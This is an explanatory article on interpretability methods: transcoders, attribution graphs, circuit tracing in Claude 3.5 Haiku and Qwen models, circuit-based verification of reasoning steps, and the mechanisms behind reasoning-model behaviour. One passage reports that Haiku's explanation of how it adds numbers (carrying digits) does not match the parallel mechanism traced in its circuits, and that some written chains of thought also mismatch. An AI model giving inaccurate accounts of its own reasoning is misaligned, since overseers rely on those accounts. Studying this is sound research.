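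A feature can also affect accuracy without taking part in the reasoning. If suppressing it stops the model from stating its final answer in the expected form, a correct solution counts as wrong. The suppression experiments on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B show that this failure is easy to cause. To check for it, researchers could suppress each feature while the model works through the problem, restore it for the final answer, and see whether accuracy still falls.

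## Tracing a chain of features with transcoders and attribution graphs

If removing a "Stevie Wonder" feature stops the model from answering "Lula", we know that the feature affects the answer, but not which features switched it on or which ones it switches on in turn. A circuit is a map of these connections for one behaviour. MLPs make this map hard to draw because a feature below an MLP influences a feature above it through thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds nonlinearly, so the strength of the connection depends on whatever else is in the vector.

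### Replacing the MLPs with sparse features

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, tackled this with transcoders, which imitate what an MLP does instead of reconstructing what a vector contains. A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder as an SAE, with feature codes f, but it receives the MLP's input x, and the loss compares its result ŷ with the MLP's output:

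‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² + λ‖f‖₁.

Each transcoder feature has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the residual stream when active. In a blind comparison on a 410-million-parameter model, Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features and 38 of 50 SAE features, so training a transcoder to predict the MLP's output, rather than reconstruct its own input as an SAE does, doesn't seem to make features harder to interpret.

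Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, used a cross-layer version. Its features read the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one, so the approximation of layer ℓ adds up contributions from all layers k up to ℓ:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) f_k.

Cross-layer transcoders shorten the chains that researchers have to follow. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately for each layer produce a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merges them into features at layer 1. But Ameisen and colleagues point out that the per-layer version also contains Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other over several layers, and if the real model does this too, the cross-layer version hides it. The number of steps in a circuit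 therefore depends partly on the tool used to trace it.

Barez and colleagues list the extra training this approach requires as a disadvantage. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100, a data-centre chip, would take about 210 hours for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version.

A replacement model uses the transcoder's outputs in place of all the MLPs and leaves attention unchanged. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, excluding tokens that were very easy for the original to predict. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports 59% for GPT-2 Small.

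### Building the graph for one prompt

The replacement model picks a different token from the original half the time, so Ameisen and colleagues correct it separately for each prompt. They run the original model, record the difference between each MLP's output and the transcoder's, and add that difference to the transcoder's output as a constant. If the MLP outputs (3, 1) at some token and the transcoder gives (2.6, 1.1), the error term is (0.4, −0.1). They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on that prompt. The resulting local replacement model reproduces the original's activations and output exactly.

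That match is no evidence that the transcoder is any good. A transcoder that always returned zero would achieve it too, with the error terms doing all the work. The useful consequence of the construction is that effects become linear. Frozen attention is just a weighted sum, and frozen normalisation is multiplication by a constant, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. The contribution of a source feature s to a target feature t is the weight of the edge between them,

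A(s→t) = a_s × (e_t · J d_s),

where a_s is the source's activation, d_s its decoder direction, e_t the target's encoder direction, and J the frozen linear map from one place in the network to the other. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* applies the same formula to models that also take images (2026).

Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 5 and a decoder direction of (0.6, 0.2), and a "Texas" feature at the same token in a higher layer has an encoder direction of (1, 0.5). Without attention in between, J leaves the decoder direction unchanged, so the dot product is 0.7 and the edge weight is 5 × 0.7 = 3.5. If the transcoder is cross-layer and the Dallas feature also writes (0.1, 0.4) at another layer below the Texas feature, the dot product rises by 0.3 and the edge weight becomes 5. If the Texas feature is at a later token, the signal must pass through attention. If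 a head gives the Dallas position a weight of 0.8 and turns (0.6, 0.2) into (0.2, 0.6), the dot product is 0.5 and the edge weight through that head is 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2.

Suppose the Texas feature at the Dallas token has a threshold of 2 and receives 5 from "Dallas", 1 from "state" and 0.5 from an error term. The total of 6.5 switches it on. Deleting "Dallas" would leave 1.5 and switch it off, while deleting "state" would leave 5.5 and keep it on. Researchers can use an attribution graph, which collects all the edges for one prompt, to make such predictions and then test them on the original model.

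Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide what to keep, Ameisen and colleagues convert the absolute edge weights into shares of each node's input, multiply the shares along every path to the output, and add up the results. In the example, Dallas supplies 5/6.5, or 77%, of the Texas feature's input. If Texas supplies half the input to the "Austin" output, the path from Dallas through Texas has an influence of 0.38. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 20% of the explained behaviour. A person then reads the remaining features and groups those with similar roles. For instance, three features that respond to "digital" in different spellings and contexts become one box in the diagram.

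### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The model correctly completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features activate a group of Texas features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote the name of some capital. Both groups feed into features that promote "Austin". An edge also runs directly from the Dallas features to these "say Austin" features. The model therefore seems to use the two-hop route through Texas and a shortcut at the same time.

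The researchers tested the diagram on the original model by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features, left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but not Texas. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model continue with something that wasn't a capital.

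The substitution test used California features taken from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". Suppressing the Texas features and activating the California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, but some needed a stronger intervention.

Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit. But some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. Their technique holds the layers inside the intervention range at the values it sets, so direct effects on features there have to match the graph. For this reason, they regard changes in the model's output as the best evidence, and by that standard the California swap is a strong result.

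Swapping in California doesn't show how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut, because a strong enough push on California could override both. Neel Nanda's objection to swaps between countries, that two clues may simply add up to the right answer, also applies to the second hop. "Texas" and "say a capital" each promote "Austin", and inhibiting either one weakens "say Austin". That result is consistent with a lookup that needs both inputs, but also with a sum of two separate effects. The evidence for the first hop is stronger, since the Texas features depend on Dallas and come after it.

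### Two routes to 36 + 59

Arithmetic allows much more exact feature labels. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the researchers could plot each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, instead of guessing its role from examples of text. They found two main parallel routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

| Stage | Approximate route | Last-digit route |
|---|---|---|
| Read an input | Adding something near 57 | Adding something that ends in 9 |
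| Combine the inputs | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 |
| Property of the sum | Near 92 | Ends in 5 |

Neither result is the answer, but 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The middle row is there for a mathematical reason, which Ameisen and colleagues explain. A feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on the first number and one that depends on the second. Writing g for this input,

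g(1, 4) + g(2, 3) = g(1, 3) + g(2, 4).

If each number contributes separately to a feature's input, a feature for "the sum is 5" would need a positive input for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same combined total, because they use the same four numbers, so the feature would also respond to at least one of them. No feature can therefore compute a general sum in one step. The model first needs features for narrower combinations, such as "ends in 6 plus ends in 9", which work like entries in a memorised addition table.

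Inhibiting the last-digit features for either number suppressed the whole last-digit route but left the "near 92" features mostly intact. Suppressing "ends in 6" made the model answer 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The results support the separation of the routes well, but the exact wrong answers are less predictable.

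Unlike the supposed reasoning features in the previous section, the table-entry feature also responds to its operation in texts that look nothing like sums. One such text is a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is 1959 plus its number, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The feature is active when the model predicts the year, and when Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

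The same features can serve as a step in a longer calculation. On "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the features for 4 + 5 promote the answer "9", but they also feed into features that use 9 as an input to the multiplication. Other features, which track the type of expression, help the multiplication outweigh the direct answer "9", and the model answers 27.

When asked how it got 95, Haiku gave the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The researchers traced the answer in that same conversation and found the same features as before. Both the explanation and the graph include the memorised fact that 6 plus 9 ends in 5. But carrying is sequential, because the tens digit depends on the ones, while in the graph the approximate and last-digit routes run in parallel. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating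 explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. They traced some written chains of thought in the same paper and found mismatches there too.

### What the graphs leave out

These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even for those prompts the findings cover only a small part of the mechanism.

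Error terms are one reason a chain of features can't always be traced back to its cause. The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, about 235 of them active per token, and its normalised reconstruction error on the MLP outputs is still 21.7%. An error node feeds into other nodes but has no inputs, so tracing backwards stops there. In one example, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and Haiku refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, which made it impossible to trace the refusal to its cause.

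Small errors compound along a chain of features. Ameisen and colleagues measure their effect with two scores, completeness and replacement. Completeness is the share of input to the important nodes that comes from features instead of error nodes. Replacement is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt instead of to error nodes. If error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of three steps, completeness is 0.8 but replacement is only 0.8³, or about 0.51. One representative graph from a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while its per-layer counterpart scored 0.78 and 0.37. The researchers chose not to measure how much the simplified diagrams, such as the one for Dallas, explain on their own.

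The local replacement model also responds to interventions somewhat differently from the original model. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the two models point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies compound over more layers, and the sizes of the effects diverge more than their directions. The graph's ranking of influences is more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another and the effect of removing the first feature. A graph is therefore more reliable for identifying which features matter to which others than for predicting how much an answer will change.

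*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes an older way to build circuits from features, for which researchers have measured coverage directly. The nodes are SAE features from the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream, plus the SAEs' errors. Each node is scored by how much a measure m of the output would change if the node's activation were replaced with its value on a contrasting prompt. To save time, this change is estimated from gradients. The circuits usually describe a set of similar prompts instead of one, and their edges are approximate because the original MLPs remain in place.

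To test a circuit C, they set everything outside it to its average value and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ the empty circuit. On choosing between singular and plural verbs, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, compared with about 1,500 neurons for half of it. The comparison favours the features, because each error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret, and removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model. The test also leaves the earliest layers intact.

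For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like does", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold for including a node so that the circuit would be small enough to annotate by hand. The resulting circuit had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21, so it explains about a fifth of the model's behaviour.

A partial circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors' biographies from nurses', using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. They found 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and removed those 55. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy on profession then rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, and the rate at which its outputs matched gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, where 50% is chance.

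### Why attention goes where it goes

An attribution graph with frozen attention shows what information moved between tokens, but doesn't explain why it moved. When Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the original graph has an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output and little else. It leaves out the interesting part of the computation, which is how the model came to attend to that earlier token.

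Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added this in July 2025. The query and key behind an attention score are both linear functions of the residual stream, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term per pair of features:

score = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (u_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and errors.

Here a_i and u_i are the strength and direction of a feature at the token the head attends from, b_j and v_j are the strength and direction of a feature at the token it attends to, and W_QK is a fixed matrix for the head. If the strengths are 2 and 3 and the term in brackets is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge, so they know which scores to explain.

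In the "Sally" case, some attention heads first mark the name as one that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from these heads' keys made the model predict generic names for an aunt.

The earlier graphs could miss much of how a model answers a multiple-choice question. When Haiku chose option B, 1945, as the year World War II ended, the original graph attributed the choice to the letter B. The new method found heads that attend to "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. The method couldn't explain how the model had worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes obscured that step.

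Haiku seems to check some statements without first working out the correct answer. When it is asked whether a banana is yellow, one set of attention heads responds if the colour and the fruit match, and another set responds if they clash. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the banana's colour and compares it with the one given. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads flipped the answer from yes to no. The same heads help check "18+5=23?", again without clear signs that the model works out 23 first. It seems to use features for numbers that are 5 apart. A correct verdict on a sum is therefore weak evidence that the model has calculated the sum, and a model may not compute an intermediate result even when it looks logically necessary.

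The extension has two drawbacks. To keep track of individual heads, the researchers switched from transcoders to SAEs on the residual stream, so effects through the MLPs are no longer linear. The method also explains attention scores one at a time, whereas the final attention weights depend on how the scores of all the tokens compare. Finding out why a head attended to one token rather than another still takes manual work.

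### Grouping features automatically

Sorting features into groups by hand takes an experienced person around two hours per prompt and depends partly on their judgement. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) use fixed rules instead. A language model writes a few short prompts about the concepts in the original, such as "A state in the United States is Texas", and the rules classify each feature by where it is active across them. In the Dallas prompt, one feature peaks on "is" and might detect that word. In the other prompts it peaks on "is", "the" or "as", always just before "capital", so the rules label it as promoting "capital".

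They compared the result with a public human annotation of the same Dallas graph for Gemma 2 2B. In the swap test, they started from each of the 49 other states and tried to change the model's answer to Austin.

| | Automatic groups | Human groups |
|---|---|---|
| Features included | 458 of 1,182 | 21 |
| Completeness | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Replacement | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Successful swaps to Austin | 40 of 49 | 38 of 49 |

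Random features from the same layers never worked. Only the Dallas graph has human labels, so both columns use automatic groups for the starting state, and the swap comparison tests the two sets of labels on a single target. Across all 2,450 pairs of states, 72.8% of swaps worked. The rules worked better for some categories than others, with success rates of 77.8% for book authors identified by a character, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters.

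A successful swap here is better evidence that the features are labeled correctly than that the model reasons in two hops. Birardi and Paulo tried every combination of city, state and capital features, searched for an intervention strength that worked, and counted the swap as a success if any combination worked. Some combinations include features that promote the answer, and amplifying "say Austin" can produce "Austin" without involving the Texas features. Success rates for the state features alone would better test the middle step.

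### From one prompt to a general claim

An attribution graph describes one prompt. To find a circuit that applies across prompts, one can look at the parts of an edge that don't change. Dunefsky and colleagues point out that a direct edge is the product of an activation, which depends on the prompt, and a dot product between two features, which doesn't. However, many of the largest dot products link unrelated features, because millions of directions share one residual stream and overlap by accident. Ameisen and colleagues filter the dot products by how often two features are active together. This gives more sensible lists but discards inhibition, because a feature that reliably suppresses another is hardly ever active alongside it. They got a clear general picture only within a narrow domain, two-digit addition.

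The alternative is to make many graphs and test one hypothesis on all of them. This approach has gone furthest for planning, where the hypothesis came from a single poem. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and found "rabbit" features active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. Suppressing these features changed both the rhyming word and the words leading up to it. In 25 other poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" features at the line break made the next line end in that word 70% of the time. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

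*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning by two conditions. The model must represent a word or concept internally, and that representation must cause the model to write the word or concept later (forward planning). The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that prepare for it (backward planning). For example, after "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. This would meet the first condition, but the second requires the representation to help produce the "is" in between, which is unlikely because the model would write "is" anyway. A probe's success at predicting a future word doesn't establish either condition, because both require the representation to affect what the model writes.

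They tested five Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences like "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model must already represent the word "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it, and its graphs contained accountant features that fed into features for "an". Deleting such planning features made "an" less likely but hardly affected "a", the more common article, which the model can produce by default. Amplifying them fivefold in the failed cases made "an" much more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often get these sentences wrong.

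The planning features for "accountant" promote "an" largely through intermediate features, rather than through a chance overlap between "accountant" and the output direction for "an". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified the planning features again while holding all other features fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. They also found similar features for choosing between "is" and "are" in "Now there is 1", where the model is less likely to be treating the words as a single unit, as it might with "an accountant".

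Hanna and Ameisen found only partial evidence that the 14-billion-parameter model plans a whole line. Given 985 opening lines, it completed the couplet with a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those of another rhyme produced the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. To test for backward planning, they took the lines written with and without this intervention, removed the last word of each, and had the model finish both while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced the new rhyme equally often for both, so although the intervention had changed the earlier words, those changes didn't make the new rhyme more likely.

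The test may be somewhat too strict, because the features represent sounds such as "-ayed" rather than particular words, and a sound that fits dozens of words gives the model little to prepare for. In a minority of couplets, the larger models had features for one upcoming word. When the researchers activated such features in the middle of ordinary stories, the models sometimes wrote a fitting phrase, such as "in the night", and the larger models did so more often. Haiku's planning of "rabbit" may thus be a more developed form of an ability that is only starting to appear at 14 billion parameters. Nanda failed to reproduce a planned-rhyme experiment on the larger Qwen 3.6 27B, which suggests that size alone doesn't determine whether a model has this ability.

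## What circuits reveal about written reasoning steps

A chain of thought can run to dozens of steps and thousands of tokens, so sorting its attribution graphs by hand is too slow. Some researchers instead reduce each graph to a list of measurements and train a classifier to predict from them whether a step is wrong. Others build graphs only from what changed when an ordinary model was trained to write long chains of thought.

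### Grading steps by their graphs

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) presented Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV) in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct write solutions to three kinds of problem: expressions built from True and False, arithmetic expressions with up to ten operators, and word problems from GSM8K.

They first replace every MLP with a transcoder that has 131,072 features, at most 128 of which are active on any token. For each written step, they trace a graph back from the model's prediction at the step's last token and keep the part that carries 80% of the influence. They turn this graph into a fixed list of numbers and train a classifier made of many small decision trees to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

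Some of the numbers describe the prediction as a whole, such as how many features are active and how probable the top token is. Others describe the nodes, including how strongly they are active, how much influence they have and which layers they are in. The rest describe the connections between nodes, such as density, which is the share of possible connections that exist. A graph with 5 nodes and 6 of the 20 possible edges has a density of 0.3. None of the numbers show what a feature stands for, so a graph that runs through "Texas" and one that runs through "California" would give the classifier the same numbers if their strengths and connections matched.

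For the two artificial tasks, the researchers kept a label only if a larger Llama model and a program that evaluates the expression agreed on it. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded every step after the first mistake, because it's unclear whether a correct calculation that uses a wrong number counts as correct. Mistakes are rare in the resulting data, at 0.2% of steps for True/False expressions, 1.2% for arithmetic and 6.6% for GSM8K.

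The table gives each method's AUROC, which is the chance that the method gives a randomly chosen incorrect step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 50%.

| Method | True/False | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score based on output probabilities | 58.8% | 76.5% | 62.6% |
| Linear probe on the step's average vector | 52.9% | 54.2% | 55.9% |
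| CRV, trained on the same task | 75.9% | 92.5% | 70.2% |
| CRV, trained on True/False only | – | 69.6% | 44.4% |
| CRV, trained on arithmetic only | 61.6% | – | 57.0% |
| CRV, trained on GSM8K only | 45.8% | 55.1% | – |
| CRV, trained on all three | 65.2% | 90.5% | 70.6% |

CRV beats every baseline on its own task, but even on arithmetic it is far from usable as an error detector. At the setting that catches 95% of arithmetic mistakes, it also flags 37% of the correct steps. In 10,000 steps with 120 mistakes, it would catch 114 mistakes and wrongly flag about 3,700 correct steps.

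The probes may be a weak comparison. On two of the three tasks, the linear probe worked best on the token embeddings, before the model had computed anything. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports 81% for a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B that predicts whether a whole solution to a competition problem is wrong. That task is different and has far more errors to learn from, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the result suggests that a better probe could close some of the gap.

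The wiring measurements also contribute less than the method's name suggests. On arithmetic, removing them lowers the AUROC from 92.5% to 90.9%, while removing the node measurements lowers it to 88.3%. The groups of measurements overlap, so each can partly make up for the loss of another. Still, most of the signal seems to come from how many features are active, how strongly they are active, and how much influence they have.

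### Detecting mistakes or predicting them

The classifier mostly fails on tasks it wasn't trained on, and in two cases it does worse than guessing, which suggests it hasn't learned what faulty reasoning looks like in general. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. The classifier may instead have learned which steps are hard. Multiplying −9 by 54 is harder than adding 6 and 3, and it may activate different features even when the model gets it right. A classifier that recognised only hard steps would still score well, because hard steps go wrong more often.

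The length of the expression can't fully explain the classifier's lead. The classifier keeps its lead when the researchers test it separately on expressions with five, seven and ten operators, although the model's final accuracy falls from 87% to 53% over that range. But steps within one expression also differ in difficulty, which could still explain the lead.

In a less prominent test, the researchers built each graph at the last token of the previous step, before the model had begun the step being judged. The classifier's AUROC was 86.0% on arithmetic, 68.7% on True/False expressions and 70.3% on GSM8K. These early graphs can reflect a flawed plan or a high risk of error, but not a mistake the model makes while writing the step. On GSM8K they do as well as graphs built afterwards, so there the classifier appears to predict mistakes rather than detect them. On the other two tasks, the later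 graphs raise the AUROC by about seven points, possibly because they reflect the mistake itself.

Even the later graph isn't centred on the mistake, because it explains the token after the step, and the mistake may be in an earlier word, such as "Multiply" where the model should have written "Add".

Researchers have tested probes by comparing right and wrong attempts at the same problem, which removes differences in difficulty between problems. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems. For the 24 problems that Llama 3.1 8B got right on some attempts and wrong on others, the average error score was 0.56 for wrong solutions and 0.36 for right ones. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the scores were closer, at 0.50 and 0.45. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) found that simple facts about a logic question, combined with the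 model's confidence in its tokens, predicted success about as well as a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning. But between two answers to the same question, the probe scored the correct one higher 74% of the time. Probes therefore seem to detect both difficulty and something specific to the attempt. Researchers could test whether graphs do too by sampling several versions of a step from the same starting point and comparing the graphs of the right and wrong ones.

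The same question arises for related work. *CodeCircuit* (2026) takes nearly the same measurements for lines of code that a model has written. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) measures the graphs of answers based on retrieved documents, and finds that correct answers have deeper graphs that draw on the evidence more evenly. This difference could reflect better reasoning, or questions whose documents make the answer easier to find.

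### Two corrected mistakes

Zhao and colleagues also used the graphs to repair two errors. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly wrote 5 + 9 = 14 but then multiplied 7 by 14, skipping the second addition. The classifier flagged this step, and the researchers traced its most important measurements to an unusually active feature in the last layer, a feature they associated with multiplication. When they set this feature to zero and let the model write the step again, it added 7 to get 21 and reached the correct answer, 147. In the second case, the model turned −(5 + 4 × 9) into −1 − 41 = −42. Amplifying a multiplication feature made it write −1 × 41 = −41 instead.

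These interventions change the answer, which a classifier's score alone could not show. But the first feature is in the last layer, so suppressing it may only have made "Multiply" less likely when the main alternative was "Add", without changing how the model works out the order of operations. The researchers present the two cases as a proof of concept and give no success rate. It would also help to know how often the same edit spoils a correct step.

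Attempts to use error probes this way have been less successful. Yuan and colleagues subtracted their probe's error direction while two models were writing. This raised accuracy by at most four points, and at the highest strength it lowered the smaller model's accuracy by six. Later layers may not use the direction a probe finds, whereas a transcoder feature is at least part of an approximation of the model's computation.

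CRV takes far too much computation for routine checking. Zhao and colleagues trained the transcoders on 32 H200 chips, and each reasoning step then needs its own graph. Hanna and Ameisen report that building a graph takes seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one. At one minute per graph, the 155,434 arithmetic steps would take 108 days on a single machine. Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as a scientific tool and say it takes orders of magnitude more computation than methods that read only outputs or hidden vectors.

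### Isolating what reasoning training changed

Developers make a reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 by training an existing one, called the base model, further. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, developed a way to isolate what this training does to the MLPs. At each layer they keep the base model's MLP and train a transcoder T to supply the difference:

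MLP_reasoning(h) ≈ MLP_base(h) + T(h).

If the base MLP outputs (2, 1) at some token and the reasoning model's MLP outputs (2, 1.5), the adapter has to supply only the difference, (0, 0.5). Where the two MLPs agree, it can output zero. The adapters therefore need an average of 0.1 to 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders. Attention and all other parts come from the reasoning model, so the method doesn't explain how those parts changed.

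The adapters are trained to match the reasoning model's predictions and internal vectors. An additional loss, computed by feeding the vectors from one model into the remaining layers of the other, makes adapters in later layers less likely to compensate for errors in earlier ones.

The main experiments compare a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their top predictions differ on 39% of tokens. Using the reasoning model's attention with the base model's MLPs reduces this to 29%, and adding adapters reduces it to between 9% and 14%. With an adapter that has 1.4 active features per token, average accuracy on four benchmarks rises from 29% to 55%, and the average answer grows from about 1,200 tokens to 7,200.

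Hu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini sort this adapter's features by the text that activates them and the words they promote. About 48% concern general language, 37% concern mathematics, science or code, and only 9% concern behaviour typical of reasoning models, such as hedging, backtracking and checking. The same procedure put about 3% of ordinary MLP neurons in the last group, in both the base model and the reasoning model. As Ma and colleagues showed for SAE features, a feature could be put in this group because it responds to the style of reasoning. Hu and colleagues use "reasoning features" as a convenient name and don't claim that the features are important for genuine reasoning.

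They also removed each group from the full adapter:

| Removed features | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Subject matter | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | −2.7 | −2,240 |

Hu and colleagues emphasise that, relative to the other groups, reasoning features affect length more than accuracy. But removing them also causes the largest absolute drop in accuracy, even though they are by far the smallest group.

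A much smaller set of 811 "template" features, which are active almost only on fixed formatting at the start of the conversation, accounts for more of the gain. Adding just these to the version without adapters brings average accuracy to 46.5%, about two thirds of the way from 29% to 55%. Part of the reason may be that the version without adapters breaks down into repetitive text in about a third of its answers, so some of the apparent gain in reasoning ability could be a gain in coherence.

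### Why the model writes "Wait"

Hu and colleagues then traced one prediction on a competition problem about number bases. After about 1,100 tokens, the model had correctly concluded that the sum was 70, yet its most likely next token was "Wait". In the attribution graph, this prediction came mainly from adapter features that promote words of hesitation. Those features received input from the template features and directly from the words in the text. The researchers found no meaningful contribution from the proposed answer, "70", and no adapter features that checked it or represented uncertainty about it.

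In this case, the changes from training seem to trigger hesitation without first checking the answer. The base model's own MLPs may still do some checking, but the graph wouldn't show it because it includes them only as paths through which the adapter features, words and outputs affect one another.

To test the graph, the researchers collected all 4,812 features that strongly promote "wait", "hmm", "but" or "alternatively", along with the 811 template features, which together make up about 2.5% of the adapter. Removing them reduced "wait" from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. The way the researchers chose the features nearly guaranteed this drop, but not the effects on length and accuracy. Answers became less than half as long, while accuracy held steady on three of the four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on the hardest, AIME 2025. Adding both groups to the version without other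 adapter features restored the full rate of "wait" and about three quarters of the length, but adding either group alone had little effect.

Suppressing the same features in the reasoning model itself also shortened its answers, with a somewhat larger drop in accuracy. Much of the hesitation in its written reasoning therefore seems unnecessary for reaching the answer, at least on easier problems.

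### Steering a base model into reasoning

If hesitation depends largely on what the base model already computes, other reasoning behaviour may too. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to make base models reason without retraining them. They averaged a reasoning model's activations over each sentence and trained a very small SAE on the averages, with 5 to 15 features in the versions they used. Each feature stands for one kind of step, such as checking a result. For each kind, they trained a vector that pushes the base model towards the reasoning model's next token.

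During the test, the base model writes the solution while the reasoning model runs alongside it. When their top predictions differ, the SAE identifies the kind of step from the reasoning model's activations, and the matching vector steers the base model. The researchers measured

gap recovered = (steered accuracy − base accuracy) / (reasoning accuracy − base accuracy).

The results depend strongly on how developers trained the reasoning model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own successful attempts, while distillation trains it to imitate another model's written reasoning. The table compares three models built on Qwen2.5-32B.

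| Reasoning model (training) | Base, MATH-500 | Steered, MATH-500 | Reasoning, MATH-500 | Gap recovered, MATH-500 | Gap recovered, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (reinforcement learning) | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (distillation) | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% | 32% |
| QwQ (both) | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% | 29% |

Across three benchmarks, steering recovers an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper reports an average of 11% for distilled models, which matches its results only if QwQ is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, while distillation adds new ones.

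The researchers give evidence that the steered model isn't just copying the reasoning model. They steer only 5% to 12% of tokens for the models trained by reinforcement learning, and they use too few vectors to encode answers. Recovery also falls from about 77% to between 20% and 28% when they choose the kind of step at random, so it matters which vector they apply.

The recovered gap may not all be reasoning. The 32-billion-parameter base model scores 69.5% on GSM8K, slightly below the 7-billion-parameter version's 71.5%. Something other than mathematical ability, such as failing to finish an answer properly, may be lowering the larger model's score, and steering could help with that too.

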